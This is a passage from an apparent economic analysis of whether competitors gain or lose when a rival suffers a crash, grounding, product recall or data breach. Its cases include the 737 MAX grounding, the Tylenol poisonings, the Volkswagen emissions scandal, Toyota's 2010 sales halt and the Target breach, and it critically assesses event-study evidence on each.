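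The market's reaction to a crash in New York on 12 November 2001 shows how strong the fear can be. An American Airlines jet came down shortly after take-off, two months after the 11 September attacks. CNN/Money's *Crash could hurt air travel* (2001) reported that shares in the airline's parent company fell by as much as 28% in early trading and closed down 9%. Other airlines' shares also closed sharply lower, even though investigators said the same day that they suspected an accident. Investors were already worried about demand for air travel, so the same crash might have hurt rivals less a year earlier.

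Some of this fear fades quickly. Kaplanski and Levy (2010), in *Sentiment and stock prices*, estimated that the whole stock market lost more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, while the economic loss was no more than $1 billion. Prices reversed within two days. An event window that closes the day after a crash may therefore capture a loss that mostly disappears by the end of the week.

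### Whether passengers really left

Share prices reflect what investors expected passengers to do. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined passenger demand directly by comparing an airline's traffic after an accident with the traffic expected without it. They found little or no loss of demand before 1978, when the American government still controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs of a loss after deregulation.

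The airlines' share prices fell significantly, but the average loss of $4.5 million was very small compared with the total cost of the accidents to society. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, so lost demand is the main cost its shareholders still bear.

If the crashed airline loses few passengers, rivals can't gain many. Fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997 also suggest that few passengers switched airlines. After a crash at a large airline, other large airlines gained no passengers, and small airlines lost some. Large airlines did not start price wars against the one that had crashed. Some passengers may have switched, as Bosch and colleagues found from share prices, but the passenger figures give little reason to think many did.

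### Aircraft makers and the DC-10

Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that an aircraft maker's shares quickly lost about 0.5% after a typical accident involving one of its planes. The shares kept falling for weeks if the maker might have been at fault, but recovered if nothing suggested it was.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, the maker lost an average of $21.3 million in market value. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss, which suggests that investors also expected airlines to buy fewer of the maker's aircraft. A rival maker might win those lost sales.

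On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10, a wide-body jet made by McDonnell Douglas, lost an engine as it took off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded the model on 6 June and let it fly again on 13 July. Investigators traced the engine's loss to damage the airline's mechanics had caused during maintenance.

The five-week grounding of the DC-10 was long enough for airlines with other aircraft to carry some extra summer passengers, but far too short for an airline to order and receive a replacement jet. It also did not save the DC-10's closest competitor, Lockheed's TriStar, which had lost money for years. Lockheed announced in December 1981 that it would stop making the aircraft.

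### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes involving flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The grounding was long enough for a rival to respond. Boeing had designed the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a fuel-efficient jet from the European maker Airbus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
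| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia; the FAA lets the model keep flying |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11–13 March 2019 | China grounds the model first; the United States is among the last to do so |
| January 2020 | Boeing stops building the MAX |
| May 2020 | Boeing starts building it again |
| November 2020 | The FAA lifts the grounding |

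Airbus shares reached a record €114.58 on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, BusinessDay reported. Boeing's shares fell 6.15% that day. Investors apparently expected Airbus to gain, but these price changes are not adjusted for the movement of the overall market. In a master's thesis, Witting (2020) ran an event study of both crashes and found a negative reaction among aircraft makers as a group. The group contained only Boeing and Airbus, so Boeing's losses could produce that result even if Airbus gained.

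In principle, comparing the two crashes can separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the stop, because only the second crash led to a grounding. *Guilt through association* (Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin, 2021) made this comparison for airlines that had ordered the MAX. It found that after the second crash, several airlines that flew only Boeing aircraft, including Southwest and Ryanair, had significant losses, while most airlines with mixed fleets did not. Ryanair had ordered 135 MAX jets but had received none, so its investors must have been worried about future deliveries.

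The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Taken literally, the estimate for Southwest means an abnormal loss of about 2% a day for 20 trading days, or about a third of the company's value. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the grounding from that of the crash before it. A second crash within five months made a dangerous flaw in the aircraft much more likely, and investors would have reacted to that even if regulators had done nothing.

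### Boeing's incidents in 2024

Airbus also seems to have gained from Boeing's later failures. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) covers eight pieces of bad news from the first half of 2024, none involving a death. In the first, on 5 January, an Alaska Airlines MAX lost a panel from its side in mid-flight.

| Shares | Average abnormal return over three days |
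|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% |
| Airbus | +2.11% |
| Embraer, a Brazilian maker of smaller jets | +2.50% |
| 55 airlines | −0.48% (not significant) |
| Airlines with an above-median share of Boeing aircraft | −1.47% |
| Airlines with a below-median share | +1.15% |

The average for all airlines is close to zero, but those that relied on Boeing lost and the others gained. This split resembles the one in the test with overlapping routes, except that it depends on reliance on Boeing rather than on shared routes.

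These figures probably overstate how certain the gains are. Three of the eight events fell on 7, 8 and 11 March, so their three-day windows count some of the same price changes more than once. Cró and colleagues used tests meant to allow for this, but they treated a Boeing loss of 1.30% over three days as statistically significant. If Boeing's unexplained movement is 1.5% a day, which would be low for a company in crisis, the noise over three days is about 2.6%, twice that loss.

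Other news also affected the averages. Embraer's largest gain, 7.44%, came in the window around 1 March, when an Alaska Airlines crew found a cargo door open after landing. American Airlines ordered 90 Embraer jets on 4 March, within the same window. Excluding that window, Embraer's average gain falls from 2.5% to 1.8%. In January, the FAA grounded many MAX 9 aircraft the day after the panel came off, so Airbus's 4.35% gain in that window reflects both the accident and the forced grounding.

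### Why Airbus could not take Boeing's customers

Airbus's deliveries rose much less than its share price might suggest. By the companies' own figures, Boeing delivered 426 fewer airliners in 2019 than in 2018 (380, down from 806), while Airbus delivered only 63 more (863, up from 800). Even that rise was not a response to the grounding, because Airbus had already planned in February 2019, before the second crash, to deliver 880 to 890 aircraft that year. Production problems later forced it to lower the target. Its net orders (new orders minus cancellations) hardly changed, from 747 in 2018 to 768 in 2019, while Boeing had more cancellations than new orders in 2019.

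Airbus had no spare aircraft to sell. At the end of 2018 it had unfilled orders for 7,577 aircraft, more than nine years of work at that year's rate. An airline that left Boeing's queue would have joined the back of Airbus's, and could expect the MAX to return to service long before a new Airbus arrived. To build faster, Airbus would have needed more engines and parts from suppliers, and more trained workers and factory space. An airline that flew only 737s would also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics.

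In the bankruptcy studies, rivals did better in concentrated industries. Among airliner makers, concentration instead helped Boeing keep its customers, because there are only two large makers and both have long queues. After the panel came off in January 2024, Bank of America's analysts told investors to expect no material effect on Boeing that year, because airlines had only Airbus to turn to, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing's shares still fell by as much as 9% the following Monday.

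A rival's shares can rise even when its order book is full, because share prices reflect profits expected over many years. A maker with a long queue can charge more for new orders or win customers who are planning for the next decade. Kieffer Duarte notes in a student thesis that the A320 family overtook the 737 as the best-selling airliner in late 2019.

Airbus also had reasons not to exploit the grounding. Dawn's *Why Airbus isn't pouncing on Boeing's 737 MAX turmoil* (2019), a Reuters report, explains that the two companies rarely compete on safety because both depend on public trust in flying. Airbus already had about 60% of the market for single-aisle jets. Rob Morris, an aerospace consultant, said Boeing could not accept a share below 40% and would have to do something fundamental if the MAX failed. Boeing might then have launched a new aircraft or started a price war, forcing Airbus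 to spend heavily in response. Airbus's head, Guillaume Faury, said the grounding did not change the medium- or long-term picture.

Spare capacity also mattered among airlines. In *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, Divakaruni and Navarro (2025) compared fares on US routes that had relied on the MAX to different degrees before the grounding. Southwest had operated two-thirds of the country's MAX flights and had few spare aircraft to replace them. Its fares rose by about 1.7%, or $4, on routes where it had flown the MAX, which was five times the increase in its operating costs. American and United had more spare aircraft, and their fares rose only in line with costs. When seats are scarce, even an airline that loses aircraft can recover part of its loss through higher fares.

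### What a forced grounding can't show

Regulators grounded the DC-10 and the MAX. Boeing recommended grounding the MAX, as iwd's *Boeing vs. Airbus* (2019) reported on 15 March, but by then aviation authorities around the world had banned it. These cases therefore can't show how investors react when a firm stops voluntarily. A voluntary stop might reassure customers that the firm takes safety seriously, or alarm them by suggesting that it has found something worse than the public knows.

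Boeing also had to wait for the regulators to end the stop, however many orders it lost. A company that pauses voluntarily can start again once it sees customers leaving, which limits how much its rivals can expect to gain. The grounding covered only one Boeing model, so Airbus could keep selling.

Boeing itself decided to stop building the MAX in January 2020, but it had little choice because it couldn't deliver the aircraft and had already parked about 400 finished ones. Investors had also had months to anticipate the decision. The pandemic cut demand for air travel within weeks of the halt. Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate of 1,200 cancelled MAX orders, but by then many airlines wanted fewer aircraft from any maker, and Airbus's deliveries fell to 566 in 2020.

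## Recalls of medicines, cars and toys

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but companies often decide for themselves to recall a medicine, car or toy. Recalls are therefore closer than groundings to a voluntary pause, and they are common enough for researchers to compare hundreds of them. However, the same announcement usually reveals the fault and withdraws the product, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in share prices is due to the incident and how much to the withdrawal.

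### Losses larger than the cost of the recall

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, ran event studies of recalled medicines and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. Shareholders of the recalling companies lost about twelve times what the recalls directly cost. That multiple may be too low, because the calculation counted each recalled unit as a total loss at its market price, while a recalled car may need only a new part. Competitors also lost significantly.

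Economists usually explain the extra loss by the value of a brand. In the lecture notes *Brand Names*, Maloney (1999) describes the higher price of a branded product as a kind of deposit. Customers pay more because they know the company would lose that premium if its quality slipped. After a recall, they are less willing to pay it. If they simply transferred their trust to another brand, competitors would gain much of what the recalling company lost. Jarrell and Peltzman's result suggests that some of the trust disappeared, or that investors expected stricter rules for everyone.

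Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper with the same title. They found no statistically significant loss even for the companies that made the recalled cars. This also undermines the finding about competitors, since investors would be unlikely to sell Ford shares over a General Motors recall that didn't lead them to sell General Motors shares.

The re-examination did not overturn the results for medicines, and most other research also finds that recalling companies lose value. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) lists six share-price studies of recalls, and only the one by Hoffer and colleagues found no significant loss. There is much less evidence that competitors of a recalling carmaker lose value.

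Freedman and colleagues describe two studies from the early 1980s in which a car recall reduced demand for the recalled model and for cars of similar size from other makers, but not for other cars from the same maker. Buyers apparently took the recall as a warning about a type of car rather than about a company. The rivals most exposed to contagion were therefore the ones with the closest substitutes, which would also gain most if buyers switched.

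A company's reputation affects how much business rivals can win when it recalls a product. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied American car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that the market penalised highly regarded carmakers more. The penalty was smaller when buyers had few equally reputable substitutes. A buyer disappointed by the most reliable brand has little reason to switch to a less reliable one.

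### Tylenol

In 1982 seven people in Chicago died after taking capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's best-selling painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. The company learned of the poisonings on 30 September and soon established that the poisoned capsules came from two different factories, so the killer had almost certainly tampered with them after they reached Chicago.

The company's withdrawal of the capsules was about as voluntary as a recall can be. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that on the following Monday the chairman, James Burke, proposed a national recall, but the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it. The FBI thought a recall would show the killer that he could bring a large company to its knees, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California,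 the FDA changed its mind, and Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

Rivals had an unusually good chance to take customers because any drug company could make acetaminophen, Tylenol's only active ingredient. American Home Products ran its factories around the clock to make more of its own version, Anacin-3, and Bristol-Myers reported strong demand for another, Datril. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, according to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983).

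But Johnson & Johnson began returning the capsules to shops within ten weeks, in triple-sealed packages, and gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. A year after the recall, Tylenol had nearly 29% of the market. Rivals had kept about six percentage points of a $1.2-billion-a-year market, or roughly $70 million in annual sales. They may have gained somewhat more, because before the poisonings Tylenol's makers had expected its share to pass 50% by 1986.

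Surveys taken soon after the poisonings help explain why Tylenol's sales collapsed and then recovered. Moore reports that 87% of Tylenol users knew the maker was not to blame, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy the stronger capsules again. Frequent users were much more willing to return than occasional ones, so the company concentrated on winning back its old customers. Rivals could expect many new buyers at once, but would find it hardest to keep the frequent users, who were the most valuable.

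After the Tylenol poisonings, the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging in November 1982 for all medicines sold without a prescription. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) compared Johnson & Johnson with 28 other drug companies. Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. The other companies lost an average of $310 million each, about $8.68 billion in total, and their losses came around the proceedings on the new packaging rules, not around the poisonings.

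On this evidence, the incident itself did not hurt rivals. Shareholders may have expected the extra sales to offset any general fear of medicines, or expected neither to matter much to large companies with many products. The regulation that followed hurt the whole industry because it applied to every drug company.

But it is hard to believe that the rivals lost $8.68 billion, which is more than seven times the annual sales of the entire American painkiller market. At a discount rate of 10%, that equals an extra cost of $868 million a year forever. The packaging rules covered many products besides painkillers, but seals and plastic bands are cheap. Investors may have feared that the rules would lead to broader regulation. Part of the estimate could also be forecast error, since the American stock market rose strongly that autumn and all 28 companies faced the same market on the same dates.

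That rising market also explains part of the gap between Johnson & Johnson's estimated loss and the actual fall in its share price. Moore records a price of $46⅛ on the night before the poisonings, a low about seven dollars (about 15%) below that within days, and a recovery to the low forties. But the market gained about 11% in October, so even a share whose price stayed flat would have fallen well short of its forecast.

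Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also finds that most of the company's loss was specific to it, far exceeding both the direct costs and the losses it shared with other makers of painkillers. Of the later medicine poisonings Mitchell examined, only another attack on Tylenol, in 1986, produced significant share-price losses. The other brands had been worth much less, so their owners had less to lose and their rivals had less to gain.

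### Lead paint in toys

Rivals did much worse in 2007, when American companies recalled many toys because of lead, mostly in paint. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator, issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 the year before. Almost all the recalled toys came from China. Freedman and colleagues compared sales of toys for infants and preschool children with those of earlier years and found that makers that had not recalled anything sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007.

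The toy makers' shared use of Chinese production explains such a large fall better than a weak economy does. All ten of the largest makers, and all but two of the largest 30, produced toys in China. In an October poll, 45% of American adults said they would avoid Chinese toys, but they had very few others to buy. Toys from elsewhere made up between 2.5% and 4.9% of infant and preschool sales throughout the three years of data, and their share in 2007 was near the bottom of that range. A weak economy probably doesn't explain the size of the fall, because book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose by about 43%.

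The recalls also left few sales for rivals to gain. About 78% of the toys involved were no longer on sale when they were recalled, so parents had no planned purchase to switch to a rival. When parents did avoid a recalled product, they often bought something else from the same company. After Mattel recalled some Sesame Street figures, its sales of that group of toys fell by 52%, adjusted for ordinary changes over time. Its infant and preschool sales outside the affected groups rose by 27.5%.

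Whether a rival gained or lost also depended on how closely its toys resembled the recalled ones. When RC2 recalled some Thomas the Tank Engine trains, rivals that made other Thomas toys sold less. Most of those toys were trains or train accessories, which parents could easily confuse with the recalled ones. After a recall of Dora the Explorer figures, rivals sold more of their own Dora products, which ranged from umbrellas to toy kitchens. Children still wanted Dora products, and parents could tell these apart from the recalled painted figures.

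The evidence from share prices is less clear than the evidence from sales. Freedman and colleagues built one index of seven listed toy makers with a recall in 2007 and another of 11 without. Between 22 May and the end of the year, the index of makers with recalls fell 25.6% and the other fell 7.6%. The researchers take this as evidence that investors gradually recognised an industry-wide problem. However, toy shares peaked on 22 May, and any index falls when measured from its peak. Measured from 3 January, the figures imply that the makers without recalls gained about 21% over the year, while those with recalls lost about 11%.

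Event studies of the individual recalls were inconclusive. The average abnormal return of a recalling company in 2007 was −0.37% over three days, which was not statistically significant. The effect on rivals was even harder to measure because 23 of the 25 recalls in the sample had another recall within the surrounding 21 trading days. Competitors' shares fell significantly after Mattel's recall of 2 August, but RC2, one of those competitors, reported disappointing earnings the same day.

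Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. As in the Tylenol case, the new rules also applied to companies that had recalled nothing. Investors may already have expected this in late 2007, and the researchers could not tell whether investors were worried about lost customers or the cost of regulation.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that fully controlled their emissions only during official tests. BMW and Mercedes-Benz then lost sales, apparently because they were also German, even though buyers who no longer trusted Volkswagen could easily have switched to a rival.

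*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared American sales of the other German brands with those of carmakers from other countries, before and after Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Using this comparison and a model of how buyers choose between cars, it estimated that the scandal made buyers value the other German cars $2,057 less on average, and that this reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

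In an earlier version of their study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated the loss at about 105,000 cars worth $5.2 billion and attributed it mainly to damage to German carmakers' shared reputation. A general move away from diesel added to the loss, while some customers who left Volkswagen reduced it by buying a BMW or a Mercedes-Benz. Contagion therefore outweighed competition for these rivals.

The 34.6% estimate looks high. The companies reported that US sales in 2016 fell by roughly 10% for the BMW brand and about 1% for Mercedes-Benz. If the scandal had reduced their combined sales by more than a third overall, those sales would have risen by nearly half in a single year without it. The estimate is easier to accept as the loss from reputation alone, before adding the customers gained from Volkswagen, but even then its size depends heavily on the model and is less convincing than its direction.

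German companies had helped create this risk. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the study notes that companies often market themselves under a shared national label. The label helps a lesser-known firm win trust abroad, but it also exposes the firm to misconduct by others using it. A BMW buyer could not inspect the car's software, and the national label was one of the few clues available.

Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, found a similar pattern across a series of car recalls. In online comments about 48 car models from four brands, complaints about one model led to more complaints about other models of the same brand and about similar models of rival brands. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and stronger from dominant brands to weaker ones than the reverse. The University of Washington's Foster School of Business summarised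 the study as a warning that a recall is not necessarily good news for competitors.

The spread of complaints also affected sales and share prices. Borah and Tellis estimated that online comments made the effect of recalls on sales about 4.5 times as large. Advertisements apologising for a recall harmed both the recalled brand and its rivals, perhaps because they reminded people of a danger they had forgotten or told them of one they had never heard about. Speaking openly about a fault may therefore harm a company's competitors as well as the company itself, at least in the short run.

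### Toyota's halt in January 2010

Toyota's crisis comes closer to separating the effect of a fault from the effect of a halt in sales, because the company announced the two five days apart. On 21 January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million cars in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick. On 26 January it stopped selling eight models there, including the Camry and the Corolla, and said it would halt the assembly lines that made them. These models accounted for more than half of its American sales.

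Toyota had little choice about the halt, though it presented it as its own decision. American law bars dealers from selling a new car under a safety recall until it is repaired, and Toyota did not yet have a repair. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, said Toyota had stopped because the government asked it to. In April the government fined the company $16.4 million, saying Toyota had known about the pedal defect for at least four months before reporting it. The halt was much closer to a forced stop than Johnson & Johnson's recall was.

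Rivals immediately tried to profit. General Motors offered Toyota owners $1,000 or an interest-free loan to switch brands, and several other carmakers made similar offers. The carmakers' own figures for January differ widely from one company to another.

| Carmaker | Change in US sales, January 2010 against January 2009 |
|---|---|
| Toyota | −16% |
| Ford | +25% |
| Hyundai | +24% |
| Nissan | +16% |
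| General Motors | +14% |
| Honda | −5% |
| Chrysler | −8% |
| Whole market | about +6% |

These figures suggest that some rivals gained, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the halt. Toyota stopped selling only for the last days of the month. January 2009 had been a terrible month for the industry, especially for the American makers, so some of them would have reported large increases anyway. Chrysler sold fewer cars despite the halt, probably because of its own problems. Sales at the two large Japanese rivals moved in opposite directions, which gives little support to the idea that buyers turned away from Japanese cars in general.

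Toyota also won back many customers. Dealers began repairing and selling the cars again in February, and in March, with generous discounts, Toyota sold about 41% more cars than a year earlier. Both Toyota and Tylenol's maker were strong companies that could soon return to the market and spend money to regain customers, and their rivals' gains depended on how quickly they could do so.

Share prices are of limited use for measuring how the halt affected Toyota's rivals. Toyota's American-traded shares fell about 8% the day after the halt, but General Motors and Chrysler, two of the companies best placed to gain, had no publicly traded shares at the time. Ford did, but on 28 January it reported its first annual profit since 2005, so any event window longer than a day would mix that news with the effect of the halt. Investors who knew the law could also have expected the halt as soon as Toyota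 announced a recall without a repair, in which case prices already reflected part of its effect.

### Do investors reward a firm for acting early?

A company that finds a fault may recall the product at once or wait until complaints or a regulator force it to. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, found that investors react worse to early recalls, even though acting early can prevent injuries, lawsuits and a worse scandal later.

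Chen and colleagues collected recalls of consumer products that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced between 1996 and 2007, and divided the companies into those that responded proactively to complaints and those that were more passive. They then used an event study to measure abnormal returns around each announcement. Share prices did worse after proactive recalls than after passive ones, across different kinds of companies and products. Chen and colleagues argue that investors take a quick recall as a sign of a serious problem, because they assume a company would not do so unless the fault threatened very large losses.

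Alternatively, companies may really act earlier when the fault is worse. Investors may then be reacting to the fault itself, and a quick response might even help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious fault costs a company 5% of its value, a minor one costs 1%, and acting early always reduces the loss by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that 60% of early recalls involve serious faults, but only 20% of late ones do.

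| | Early recalls | Late recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from the fault | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8% |
| Saving from acting early | 0.5 points | none |
| Average loss in share value | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Early recalls look 1.1 points worse, even though every company in the example benefits from acting early. A researcher could remove this bias by comparing equally serious faults, and Chen and colleagues took account of product characteristics. But a company's engineers may know things about a fault that are not in the public recall notice, such as how many more units are likely to fail.

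The two explanations also depend on each other. Investors have good reason to treat an early recall as a sign of a grave fault only if companies with grave faults tend to act early. Otherwise, investors who sold after early recalls would lose money on average and should eventually learn not to. A company that recalls early over a minor fault can still lose additional market value, because investors can't distinguish it from companies with grave faults.

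Timing could produce the same result even if the faults were no different. By the time a passive company recalls its product, customers may have complained publicly for months and some may have sued, so its share price may have fallen before the event window opens. A proactive company reveals the fault and the recall on the same day, so its whole loss falls inside the window. If both companies eventually lose 3%, but the passive one lost 2% before the recall, an event study will record a loss of 3% for the proactive company and 1% for the passive one, and delay will wrongly appear to reduce the loss.

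Later work on cars suggests the opposite. Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, found that the stock market reacted worse when carmakers took longer to recall faulty vehicles, and that carmakers took longer when the problem was more severe. The second finding weakens the argument that early action is a sign of a worse fault, at least in the car industry. Severity could therefore also account for some of the market's reaction to delay.

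The disagreement might arise because investors know more before a recall in some industries than in others. American regulators investigate car faults publicly, so investors often know that a recall may be coming and can tell when a carmaker is delaying it. Faults in toasters or pushchairs attract less attention, and investors may first learn of the problem from the recall. They then have little else to judge by, so the company's speed may be more informative.

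Customers may also value speed more than investors do. Quality Digest's *Study Reveals What Companies Should Do to Recover from Product Recalls* (2009) describes research on more than 500 toy recalls between 1988 and 2007, which found that a swift recall, with compensation for buyers, can limit the harm to a company and even improve customers' satisfaction. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because a company can lose share value in the week of a recall and still keep more of its customers over the following years. If its customers stay, its rivals gain less than you would expect from the fall in its share price.

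Investors can interpret the same recall differently. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) review marketing research and note that researchers have treated recalls as bad news about a product, as the result of short-sighted management, and as evidence of whether a company has learned from earlier mistakes. An early recall could fit any of these descriptions, so its effect on the share price probably depends on what investors already believed about the company.

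Comparing companies that sold the same faulty part but recalled it at different times would be a cleaner test. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal fragments, and 19 carmakers in the United States had used them. The danger varied between cars because heat, humidity and age made the inflators less stable, but it was far more comparable than the danger from a toaster and a pushchair. The comparison would also have to allow for contagion. Once one carmaker recalled its inflators, investors had reason to ask which of its rivals had bought the same part, so they learned little from a rival's later recall.

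## Data breaches

Toyota and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the products that had failed, but a company that loses its customers' data normally keeps operating. Share price changes around a breach therefore come close to isolating the incident effect from the effect of a pause. Breaches are also common (the break-in at Hugging Face that preceded OpenAI's pause was one), and attackers often use the same methods on many companies, which gives investors reason to worry that other companies will be breached too.

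Most researchers have found that competitors lose value after a breach, but some have found that competitors gain. Newer work suggests that even the breached company's loss may be too small to distinguish from chance.

### The company attacked

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) covers 307 hacks that exposed personal information at 224 American companies between 2005 and 2017. In the 165 cases usable for an event study, the company's shares fell 0.84% on average over three days. The average fall was 1.09% when the hack exposed financial information, such as card numbers, and 0.23% when it exposed only other personal details. That gap is not statistically significant by itself, but it is after controlling for differences between the companies.

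Shareholders seem to lose far more from a breach than the company pays to clean it up, but the evidence comes from a biased sample. For 21 attacks with known costs, Kamiya and colleagues put the shareholders' loss at $24.2 billion, about 20 times the roughly $1.2 billion that the companies paid for investigations, repairs and penalties. For recalled medicines and cars, the multiple was about 12. The calculation for breaches includes only attacks followed by a fall in the share price. Even if breaches had no effect, about half the shares would fall by chance, and adding up only those falls would produce a large "loss".

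Sales are better evidence that customers leave. In the three years after an attack involving financial information, attacked companies' annual sales growth was about 3.2 percentage points lower than that of similar companies in the same industry. Most of the effect came from large companies and retailers. The estimate is only weakly significant, and it may count some customers twice, because a shopper who switches from an attacked company to a comparison company lowers the first company's sales and raises the second's.

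Earlier studies of the attacked companies had conflicting results. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches from 1996 to 2001 and found that the companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant loss, even after separating the breaches by type, company and period.

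### Sellers of security products

Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that shares of companies that sell security technology gained an average of 1.36% over the two days, a total of about $1.06 billion per breach.

Security vendors don't compete with the breached companies, so their gain is not a competitive effect in the usual sense. Investors presumably expected other firms to worry and spend more on security. That spending is a cost to those firms, so the vendors' gain fits with contagion among the breached company's peers.

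The amount is hard to believe, though, because gains of $1.06 billion for each of 66 breaches total about $70 billion. Double counting may be part of the problem. In February 2000, attackers knocked Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and several other large websites offline within three days, and a study that treats each attack as a separate event will count the same rise in security companies' shares several times.

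### Competitors in the same industry

Kamiya and colleagues built a portfolio of each attacked company's industry competitors, weighted by market value, and found that the competitors lost too.

| Event window | Attacked companies | Industry competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | −0.84% | −0.37% |
| 5 days | −1.10% | −0.62% |
| 11 days | −1.10% | −0.92% |

The attacked companies' loss stops growing after five days, as expected once investors have absorbed the news. The competitors' loss keeps growing until it nearly matches that of the attacked companies. Investors might react more slowly to bad news about a company's competitor, but a forecast that was slightly too high every day would produce the same pattern, so the three-day figure is the most reliable of the three.

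For each extra percentage point that the attacked company lost, its competitors lost about 0.14 points more. This looks like contagion, although other bad news about the industry in the same three days would also push both down.

Competitors in finance lost more when the attack exposed financial information. They lost less when the attackers had already hit the same company within the past year and the industry was highly competitive. A second successful attack suggests that the company itself is careless, and customers in a competitive industry have many other companies to switch to.

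Two narrower studies also found contagion. *Cyber Risk Contagion and Corporate Response* reports that tourism companies lost 1.9% after announcing a breach and that the losses spread to others in the same line of business, especially hotels and restaurants. Ettredge and Richardson (2003) studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. They found that internet companies that had not been attacked also lost value, according to *Financial Impact of Information Security Breaches on Breached Firms* (Zafar, Ko and Osei-Bryson, 2012).

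### Other shops after the Target breach

On 19 December 2013 Target, one of the largest American retailers, confirmed that thieves had taken card numbers and other personal details from tens of millions of its customers. Its rivals had about as good a chance to win customers as any breach is likely to offer, because Christmas was six days away and there were other shops nearby.

Some customers did stay away from Target. InsuranceNewsNet's *Target earnings hit hard by massive data breach* reports that transactions fell 5.5% in that quarter and sales at existing stores fell 2.5%. Target said the drop came after the announcement. Nearly half the quarter had passed by then, so the fall in the remaining weeks must have been steeper than those figures.

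*Birds of a feather* (Kashmiri, Nicol and Hsu, 2017), an event study of 168 other listed American retailers, found negative abnormal returns after Target's data breach. Retailers lost more if they resembled Target in size and products or had closer ties to it through their boards. Those with stronger information technology, better marketing or a better record on social responsibility lost less.

Retailers all took the same payment cards, which may explain why the damage spread. The Boston Fed (2016) was already running a survey on payment methods when the news broke. People who answered shortly afterwards rated debit cards about 11.3% lower for the security of their personal information than people who had answered before. However, the bank's researchers expected this to reduce debit card use only slightly, so shoppers can distrust cards in general and still use them at other retailers.

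The contagion may also have been short-lived. Over the six months after the announcement, the 168 retailers' returns were statistically no different from those of similar-sized companies in other industries.

The share prices of Target's suppliers suggest that investors did expect shoppers to move. *The Impact of Data Breach on Suppliers' Performance* examined 104 suppliers and found that those highly dependent on Target lost value the day after the announcement, while those less dependent on it gained. A supplier that sells mainly through other shops loses little if customers leave Target, and might sell more elsewhere. But investors also sold shares in those other shops, which is odd if they expected the shops to sell more. Either fear of further breaches outweighed the extra sales, or one of the two results is due to chance.

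### Studies that looked for gains to rivals

Jeong, Lee and Lim (2019), in *Information security breaches and IT security investments*, studied 118 breaches from 2010 to 2017 and found that competitors' shares rose. This is the opposite of what Kamiya and colleagues concluded.

Much of the disagreement may come from which companies each study counted as rivals. Kamiya and colleagues used the whole industry, including many companies that could never serve the attacked company's customers. Jeong and colleagues used each company's named competitors, which are more likely to pick up those customers. Similarly, after airline crashes, rivals that shared routes with the affected airline did better than other rivals. Jeong and colleagues also included breaches of every type, while Kamiya and colleagues included only hacks that exposed personal information, which probably frighten customers more.

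Jeong and colleagues found that competitors gained more when the breached company had recently announced an investment in security. Investors seem to have blamed the company rather than concluding that spending on security doesn't work, which would be bad news for everyone. The researchers also examined 98 announcements of security investments and found that competitors' shares rose after those as well. They attribute this to the connections between companies' networks, since a break-in at one can give attackers a way into another.

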